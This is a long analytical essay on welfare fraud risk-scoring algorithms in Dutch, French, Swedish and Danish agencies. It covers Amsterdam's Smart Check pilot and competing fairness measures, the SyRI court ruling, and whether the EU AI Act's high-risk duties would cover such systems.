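Authorities have tended to release the models that are easiest to defend. Rotterdam released a model it had already suspended and declined to share details of the successor it was developing. Feathers points out that a full account of the suspended system appeared six years after the system started, so the people it had selected learned how it worked too late to use the information. Amsterdam was open from the start, but it was confident then that its model was fair.

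CNAF has published its newest model, which excludes nationality, gender and address. La Quadrature du Net, which is challenging the algorithm before France's highest administrative court, asked for the previous version in January 2026 and had received no answer when it submitted its *Mémoire en observations* (2026). According to the brief, CNAF was still defending the secrecy of its code in court five days after putting the new code online.

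Agencies also choose which figures to emphasize. In its press material, CNAF stresses that the algorithm selects cases for less than 1 percent of all checks. But that total includes tens of millions of automatic checks. *Note explicative datamining*, which CNAF published with the code, puts the algorithm's share of on-site checks, the most intrusive kind, at 46 percent.

Disclosure has still changed the argument in France. Both sides can now see the weights, so they can argue about whether the model is lawful instead of what it contains. The campaigners say that letting a protected characteristic raise a person's score is direct discrimination. CNAF replies that it needs the same facts to calculate benefits. The campaigners answer that people are disadvantaged when those facts are used to select them for a check, but not when they are used to work out what they are owed. Publishing more code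 will not settle this, and a court has to decide. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) said that "transparency alone is not enough" and announced that 25 organizations were now asking for a ban.

An agency can also face consequences while disclosing very little, as happened in Sweden. The data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025, after the investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, and Försäkringskassan stopped using the model during the inspection. The authority then closed the case because the risks had ceased. Stopping the model protected future applicants, but people already flagged received no finding on whether the agency had treated them lawfully.

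Public registers, in which authorities describe their own algorithms, have a similar weakness. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, Amsterdam claims that its model treats groups "more equally than it does now" on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city based this claim on tests made before the pilot, which was the first time the model affected real applicants, and the pilot went badly. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot. The entry now lists the model as "Out of use", but it still includes the claim and omits the pilot's results.

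## Can technical correction make a welfare risk score fair?

Rotterdam suspended its model in 2021, after the city's court of audit criticized it. Amsterdam tried to avoid bias from the start with a system called Smart Check. The city followed Responsible AI, a set of design, testing and consultation practices meant to make AI systems fair and accountable. It hired the consulting firm Deloitte, sought input from academics and welfare recipients, and tested the model before it affected anyone. Guo and colleagues describe how the project failed anyway.

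In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser. From 2019, the city developed Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more faulty applications. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since they must repay any excess benefits. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

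### How the city built and tested the model

Smart Check used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be proxies for ethnicity. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications with a risk score above 0.56 went on for further checks. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application merited investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

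The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports points out that more than half had the label "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective. As in Rotterdam, any bias in past investigations could carry over into the model.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly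 flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

### Why the measures of fairness disagree

Whether these results are unfair, and to whom, depends on the measure used. The original model flagged 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. Lighthouse Reports calculates four measures from such figures. In the table, "blameless" applicants are those whose applications did not warrant investigation.

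| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |

A Dutch applicant could rightly complain that the model's flags were more often wrong when they fell on Dutch people, and a blameless non-Dutch applicant could rightly reply that she was far more likely to be flagged in the first place.

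The measures disagree because the two groups differed in how often the city's staff thought an investigation was warranted. The figures imply that this was the case for about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the others. Let *p* be that share, *w* the share of flags that are wrong, and *c* the share of warranted cases that the model catches. Then

share of blameless applicants flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *w*/(1 − *w*) × *c*.

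*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) summarizes a relationship of this kind published by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. Suppose that, for both groups, 35 percent of a model's flags are wrong and it catches half of the warranted cases. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would catch 235 of the 470 warranted cases. These would be 65 percent of its flags, so it would also flag about 127 of the 530 blameless people, or 24 percent. By the same calculation, it would flag 40 percent of blameless non-Dutch applicants. Closing that gap requires letting the groups differ on one of the other two measures.

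*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) credits Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan with the general result that flags can be equally reliable for two groups, and errors equally common in both, only if the groups have the same underlying rate or the model predicts perfectly. This theorem rules out perfect equality on all the measures, but a model can still improve on several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure "will always result in increased bias" on another. In the invented model above, all four gaps are smaller than in Amsterdam's original model. The gap in flagged blameless applicants, for instance, falls from 18 percentage points to 16. To achieve this, the city would have needed a model that judged Dutch applicants more accurately, which may have been difficult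 but was mathematically possible.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell 2023) shows that many models can come close to equality on three supposedly incompatible fairness measures if a small margin of error is allowed, even when the underlying rates differ moderately. But Amsterdam's rates were 13 points apart and its model made many mistakes, so the city would probably have had to accept noticeable gaps on at least one measure.

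The underlying rates are questionable because they rest on the judgement of the city's staff, and no choice of formula can correct for bias in that judgement. If staff were too quick to find fault with migrants' applications, some of the non-Dutch people whom the model "rightly" flagged had done nothing wrong, and every measure except the first would make the model look fairer to migrants than it was.

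Amsterdam decided to equalize the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and argued that the share of flags that are wrong reflects the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The choice is reasonable, but it can have an odd consequence. If the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of each group, it would flag 28 percent of blameless Dutch applicants and 37 percent of blameless non-Dutch ones, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants are blameless. Some philosophers would not object to this. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal rates among the blameless as a measure of fairness.

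### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, giving some cases more influence and others less. Among the cases labeled "investigation-worthy", it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a faulty application, so variables correlated with nationality became less useful for prediction.

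The correction worked on the old applications. The model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew substantially. The bias against men, which the city did not try to correct, remained. Blameless parents had already been more likely to be flagged than other blameless applicants, and reweighting made this worse. The city did not notice, because it had not tested whether the model was biased against parents.

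In the summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in a live pilot. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. In late November, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project. The city estimated spending about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

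The sources differ on some dates. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, from April to July according to the register, and from April to August according to openresearch.amsterdam, a site with the city's own account of the project. Guo and colleagues mention that the pilot started with a limited set of applicants, so Lighthouse Reports may be counting only the months in which the model checked every application. One of the newsroom's pages also dates the cancellation to fall 2024, which must be a mistake, since its own methodology and the city both give November 2023. The city council endorsed the cancellation in April 2024.

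The more important disagreement is about the results. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports has better evidence on performance because it published the totals behind its findings, while the city's summary gives no figures. The two accounts are closer on bias than they look. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, which does not mean the city had shown that it was.

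### How much one pilot can prove

The 22 percent gap between women and men comes from a small number of people. Suppose, hypothetically, that the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15 percent of the time. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, that probability would be below 4 percent. Lighthouse Reports also compared eight pairs of groups, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that at least one pair shows a gap by chance.

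The city had also trained the model on data in which over half the cases warranted investigation, and the threshold of 0.56 turned out to be too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold and regards the new bias as a separate, harder problem, but the two may be connected. Moving the threshold changes which people fall just above it, and people at different scores may come from different groups. The pilot therefore measured bias at a badly set threshold, and a higher one might have made that bias smaller or larger.

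The pilot also lacked a proper comparison group. Guo and colleagues write that a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, leaving the city unable to compare the two. The comparison matters because the pilot's errors fell on women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often in the earlier test. Women quite possibly fared no worse under the model than they would have under a caseworker.

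Lighthouse Reports writes that Amsterdam followed "every piece of advice in the Responsible AI playbook". The city did more than Rotterdam or the French benefits agency, but it set its threshold on unrepresentative data, corrected for only one characteristic and never looked at parents. A more careful team could have avoided these problems, so Amsterdam's failure is weaker evidence against the whole approach than the reporters suggest. It is still good evidence that a model can pass a bias test on old cases and show bias on new ones.

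Recent research gives some reasons to expect this. In *BiasGuard*, Cohen-Inger, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note that bias can arise in live use when the data change in ways the training set did not represent. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) looked for cases in which corrected models treated people differently because of a protected trait. There were fewer such cases than before correction, but the most extreme ones often got worse, and the paper suggests that retraining had introduced new faults. This resembles what happened to parents in Amsterdam.

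Other researchers are trying to design corrections that still work when the population changes. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) compares methods by changing the proportions of different groups after training. One method, Shifty, can report that it found no acceptable model, which it did in up to half the runs at some settings. A city could treat that result as a warning before starting a pilot.

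Most of this evidence comes from standard datasets, not from welfare offices. In a Delft bachelor's thesis, *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, Versluis (2025) found that weighting reduced the differences between groups in a replica of Rotterdam's model, but the data were synthetic and had no real fraud labels. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a deployed public employment system, notes that little evidence exists on how such systems behave once agencies use them. That audit covers five years of decisions, while Amsterdam's pilot lasted a few months. The general doubt about technical correction is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly in welfare.

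### What the participants concluded

De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. This was scientifically sensible, because the pilot could settle so little. But the test subjects would have been people applying for their basic income, who could face a needless investigation or a delayed payment. The city could have kept testing without that risk by scoring new applications and leaving the decisions to caseworkers, although it would then have needed experts to check a random sample of applications to find the model's errors.

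Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought more testing would not have helped. He warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, and that correcting for them could leave it unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. Such corrections could continue indefinitely, and the groups soon become too small to test. He also questioned whether it is legitimate to predict citizens' behavior from data on past behavior. That objection is less convincing here, because Smart Check assessed applications that people had already submitted. In November 2023, he advised the council that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The pilot's poor detection supports this argument.

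The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their representatives, had reached a similar conclusion in March 2022. It argued that processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables in response but went ahead with the project. The 3 percent figure slightly understates the city's case, since the model also looked for honest mistakes that could put people in debt. Still, the council objected to the experiment itself, and changing the variables did not address that objection.

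Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, thinks the city avoided an uncomfortable question by stopping the project. The city went back to using caseworkers, whom it had found to be biased in its own analysis, and de Zwart's worry about combinations of characteristics applies to them too. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than people. Trouw writes that the city failed to develop an algorithm that was "fair beyond doubt", but no caseworker could meet that standard either.

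Caseworker bias is the best argument for continuing with the model, though it supports testing the caseworkers at least as much. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, then postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing system discriminates and added that her group had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and the burden of reporting every change in circumstances. A city can also address caseworker bias by training caseworkers, checking their decisions or choosing more cases at random.

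Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, takes a position between these camps. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) concludes that measurements and technical corrections are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination. It also matters what happens to the people an algorithm selects, and whether they can object effectively. She told Cursor, in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, that there are "a billion ways" to make a model select two groups equally, many of which may not serve the original purpose. For example, a city could equalize wrongful flags by flagging more blameless people in the group that had fewer. She thinks fair fraud detection "should be possible in some cases", but doubts that it is worth the cost.

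Geiger does not seem to have published his own answer to this question. MIT Technology Review held a roundtable on the investigation in July 2025, but no transcript of his remarks appears to be public. In their article, Geiger, Guo and Braun call the answer "far from simple", and the strongest opinions come from the people they interviewed. The reporters themselves suggest that it may be time to reconsider how fairness should be defined, "and by whom".

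## Would the EU AI Act's high-risk rules meet these demands?

The EU AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, which include many of the AI systems public authorities use for benefits. These requirements address some of Geiger and his colleagues' complaints, but most of the new information will go to regulators, not to journalists or the public. Many systems already in use won't have to comply until 2030.

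### The childcare benefits scandal and SyRI

In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and told them to repay the benefits. *Regulating AI without the people* (Alrawi, 2025) describes Franciska Manuputty, a single mother who was told to repay €30,000, relied on food banks and faced eviction. The authorities' risk-scoring system used nationality as a variable, which the Dutch data protection authority later found illegal. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

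Alrawi attributes the false accusation to the algorithm, but the algorithm was only part of the problem. Officials often reclaimed a whole year's allowance over a small mistake, and the courts allowed this for years. Disclosing the model might have exposed the use of nationality much earlier, but it would not have changed the repayment rule.

A Dutch court dealt with secrecy more directly in February 2020, in a case about Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which combined records from several authorities to look for fraud. An agency called the Information Bureau replaced names with codes, compared the records with a secret risk model, and restored the names of people it considered suspicious, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2021). The social affairs ministry then examined those cases using a method that was also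 secret. The government gave a few examples of warning signs, such as having several garages and vehicles.

Six organizations sued the state. The court in The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it, but found that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The legislation allowed authorities to use 17 broad categories of data and did not require them to tell people about risk reports on them. The court considered the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify the intrusion, and the state had not explained the risk model to the judges. The court also saw a risk of bias against poor people and migrants, and noted that authorities had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods.

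Human Rights Watch's *How the EU’s Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* reports that the government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. The judgment had little immediate effect on other systems because it concerned one piece of legislation, and Rotterdam kept using its own model until 2021. The court did not order the state to publish SyRI's model, but it treated secrecy as a legal defect in its own right because nobody could check whether the intrusion was justified.

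### Does fraud scoring count as high-risk?

Point 5(a) of the Act's Annex III covers AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. It does not mention fraud, so an agency could argue that it only uses its model to select people for checks, and that an investigator evaluates eligibility afterwards.

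The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) take a broader view. One example, which closely resembles Amsterdam's Smart Check, is a system that flags suspicious benefit applications for a human to investigate. The Commission considers such a system high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay or refusal.

Rotterdam's case is slightly less clear, since the city scored people who already received benefits. But in its draft guidelines, the Commission notes that an authority may also evaluate eligibility after granting a benefit, and that this can lead to repayment. The Act's wording also supports treating such systems as high-risk, because point 5(b), on creditworthiness, exempts systems used to detect financial fraud, while point 5(a) has no such exemption. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt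 the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026).

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that fall into a high-risk category but pose little risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work. The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, includes a tool that summarizes medical reports for a caseworker. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, even if it only chooses cases for a human to examine. EU law defines profiling as automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as someone's behaviour, reliability or economic situation. A fraud risk score does this, so an agency should not be able to use the exemption.

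It is less certain that every score comes from an "AI system". Under Article 3, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce its output, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Rotterdam's decision trees clearly qualify. A scorecard like the "fraudescorekaart" would probably fall outside the Act if officials had set the points by hand. The older French model is borderline because it learned its weights from past cases, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition put some uses of logistic regression outside the Act, in a passage that is hard to interpret.

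Human Rights Watch noted that the 2021 draft would have covered rules-based algorithms, so the final Act is narrower in this respect. An agency could now avoid the high-risk duties by replacing a trained model with a cruder scorecard, which might discriminate just as much. Data protection and equality law would still apply to the scorecard.

Some scoring may be illegal. Article 5 prohibits "social scoring", in which a system rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the rating leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated context. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud from facts with no apparent connection to it, such as a spouse's nationality. Rotterdam's use of sports and personal appearance seems open to the same objection. But the Commission also lists a system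 that predicts fraud from demographic, behavioural and financial data as high-risk rather than prohibited, provided it is not social scoring, so it evidently considers some welfare scoring lawful.

### What the duties produce, and who sees it

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A city that builds its own model is both. A national regulator, called a market surveillance authority, supervises both providers and deployers.

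| Duty | What it produces | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Checks for bias and for gaps in the training data | The provider, and regulators on request |
| Notice (Article 26) | A statement that the authority uses a high-risk system on the person | The person |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | A description of the people affected, the risks, human oversight and ways to complain | The regulator, with a summary for the public |
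| Registration (Articles 49 and 71) | An entry describing the system's purpose, inputs and basic logic | The public |
| Explanation (Article 86) | The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | The affected person, on request |

None of these duties gives journalists or the public the code, the model file or the training data. Regulators can get much closer to this "holy trinity". Under Article 74, they can have full access to the training and test data, remotely if necessary, and can demand the source code if other tests aren't enough. But they must keep trade secrets and source code confidential.

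Registration is the duty most useful to outsiders. The public entry must include the system's instructions for use, which should give its accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. If providers complete the entries carefully, people could see some of the figures that Lighthouse Reports spent months obtaining. Careless entries may resemble Amsterdam's in the Dutch register, which still repeats a claim about fairness made before the pilot. Public authorities also must not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database, so the entries should at least show which agencies have one.

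The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, slightly reduced the information providers must enter in this register. The Commission had proposed that providers no longer have to register systems they consider exempt under Article 6(3). The final text keeps that duty but no longer requires providers to summarize their reasons or list the countries where the system is available. Outsiders can still see that a provider has claimed an exemption, but will find it harder to judge whether the claim is justified.

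The notice required by Article 26 corrects one of the faults the court found in SyRI. It appears to cover everyone a system scores, not only those it selects. But it does not have to include the person's score, and a sentence in a standard letter might meet the requirement.

Article 86 goes further, but it applies only when an authority bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. An agency could argue that it bases its decision on the evidence the investigator finds, and that selection is only preliminary. Recipients could cite the SyRI judgment in response, because the court held that submitting a risk report significantly affects a person even though the report has no legal effect. However, the court was interpreting data protection law, not the AI Act. Oran, the Rotterdam man who asked for his score, could not have used Article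 86 in any case, because the model had not selected him.

The Omnibus also added Article 4a, which lets both providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. An authority that wants to test for ethnic bias directly, instead of relying on nationality, now has a clearer legal basis. Such testing remains optional for deployers. The data must be kept from other parties, so a city could not simply give them to reporters. Remote access, as in Amsterdam, seems easier to reconcile with this condition.

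Equality bodies may see more than journalists because, under the Omnibus, they can request documents through the regulator, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. Reporters also benefit indirectly, because the Act requires agencies to write impact assessments and technical documentation, and Geiger starts by requesting such documents. National freedom-of-information laws will still determine whether he gets them, and an agency as secretive as Sweden's could keep refusing.

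Providers assess their own compliance for most systems in Annex III, including those for benefits. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, criticizes this reliance on self-certification and recommends external audits. Rotterdam's experience supports her criticism, since the city had a script to test for bias but never used it.

### Would compliance have stopped Rotterdam or Amsterdam?

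Article 10 requires training data that sufficiently represent the people a system will score. Rotterdam's model would have had trouble meeting this requirement because the city's data included so few young adults. The city would also have had to look for bias and take measures against it. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum difference between groups. Rotterdam could have collected better data, removed the caseworkers' comments, documented the remaining bias and kept using the model, unless a court found that it broke equality law or the ban on social scoring.

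Amsterdam would have come much closer to complying. The city tested for bias, consulted recipients, published a description of the model and kept humans in charge of decisions. A regulator might still have objected to its training data, because they contained a much higher share of suspicious cases than ordinary applications do. The regulator would have been less likely to object that the city never tested for bias against parents, since parenthood is not one of the main grounds protected by EU equality law.

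The pilot also raises a problem of consent. The Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them into service, but Article 60 requires the regulator's approval and, normally, the informed consent of the people involved. Someone applying for a basic income can hardly refuse freely. If Amsterdam had put the system into service, it would not have needed consent, but it would have had to meet all the requirements first and monitor the results. Monitoring would probably have revealed the same poor performance that the city found and acted on without the Act.

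### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that would help providers show compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

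Under the amended Article 111, a system intended for public authorities and put into service before 2 December 2027 need not comply until 2 August 2030, unless its design changes significantly before then. The Omnibus kept the 2030 deadline but postponed the start of the high-risk rules, so more systems qualify for this grace period. The French benefits agency has used its newest model since January 2026, so the model could run until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties. An agency planning a new model also has a reason to launch it before December 2027.

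The Act's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025, with no grace period. For people an agency scores today, the ban and existing privacy and equality law are therefore more immediately relevant than the rest of the Act.

### Prohibition or conditions?

Amnesty International opposes the use of such systems in social services. Its 2024 report *Coded Injustice* found that Denmark's Public Benefits Administration, whose data-mining unit Geiger had written about the year before, used up to 60 algorithmic models. The agency used one, "Really Single", to look for unusual living arrangements among people who claimed benefits as single parents or pensioners. Another used people's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty argued that the system probably amounted to prohibited social scoring, but the agency disagreed.

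The agency also refused to give Amnesty full access to its code and data for a joint audit. Amnesty could criticize the variables and describe how surveillance affected recipients, but it could not calculate how often the models wrongly flagged different groups. Its evidence of discrimination is therefore less direct than the evidence from Rotterdam. The variable for foreign ties is still hard to defend, because it makes a connection with another country a reason for suspicion.

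Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, would allow risk profiling under strict conditions. In *Risk Profiling for Social Welfare Reexamination* (2023), a commission it convened to study Rotterdam's model advised cities to use only models they can explain, which ruled out Rotterdam's model of 500 decision trees. The commission also wanted cities to combine profiling with random selection, so that a model is not repeatedly trained on cases it selected. It would permit more variables for checks meant to help people rather than catch them. The Act does not require random selection or a simple model, so a system could comply with it and still fail Algorithm Audit's conditions.

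Human Rights Watch complained in 2021 that the draft Act's safeguards were too narrow and applied mostly to providers rather than to the agencies using the technology. Lawmakers addressed part of this complaint in the final Act by adding the impact assessment, the notice to affected people, the right to an explanation and the duty of public authorities to register their use. But they also added the exemptions in Article 6(3) and narrowed the definition of AI. As a result, the final Act protects people selected by a trained model better than the draft did, but gives less protection to those selected by a hand-written scorecard.

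Authorities that defend data-driven checks point out that they have to select people somehow. The Danish unit recovers far more money than it costs, the French agency's model finds overpayments much more often than random checks, and the SyRI court accepted the aim of fighting fraud. These are good reasons to allow some form of selection, but they do not explain why the Danish agency needs to keep its code from auditors or why a model needs variables such as foreign ties.

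The people these systems score may view them differently from everyone else. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants* (2025), Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept less accurate benefit decisions from an AI system in return for faster ones. People in general tolerated a modest loss of accuracy, but benefit claimants were less willing to accept AI. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

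The study concerned decisions on benefits, not selection for fraud investigation. Claimants might well like that use even less, since being checked does not get them paid faster. The finding also suggests that a city cannot rely on a general opinion poll or officials' good intentions to learn what recipients want. Amsterdam did ask its Participation Council, but went ahead with the project after the council objected.

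Geiger does not seem to have published an opinion on whether the Act is adequate. The Lighthouse Reports methodology for Amsterdam mentions the Act only briefly, in connection with registration. In his published work, he neither calls for a ban, as Amnesty does, nor sets out conditions for lawful use, as Algorithm Audit does. He and his colleagues have sought more access than the Act gives the public because they want outsiders to be able to run the tests themselves.
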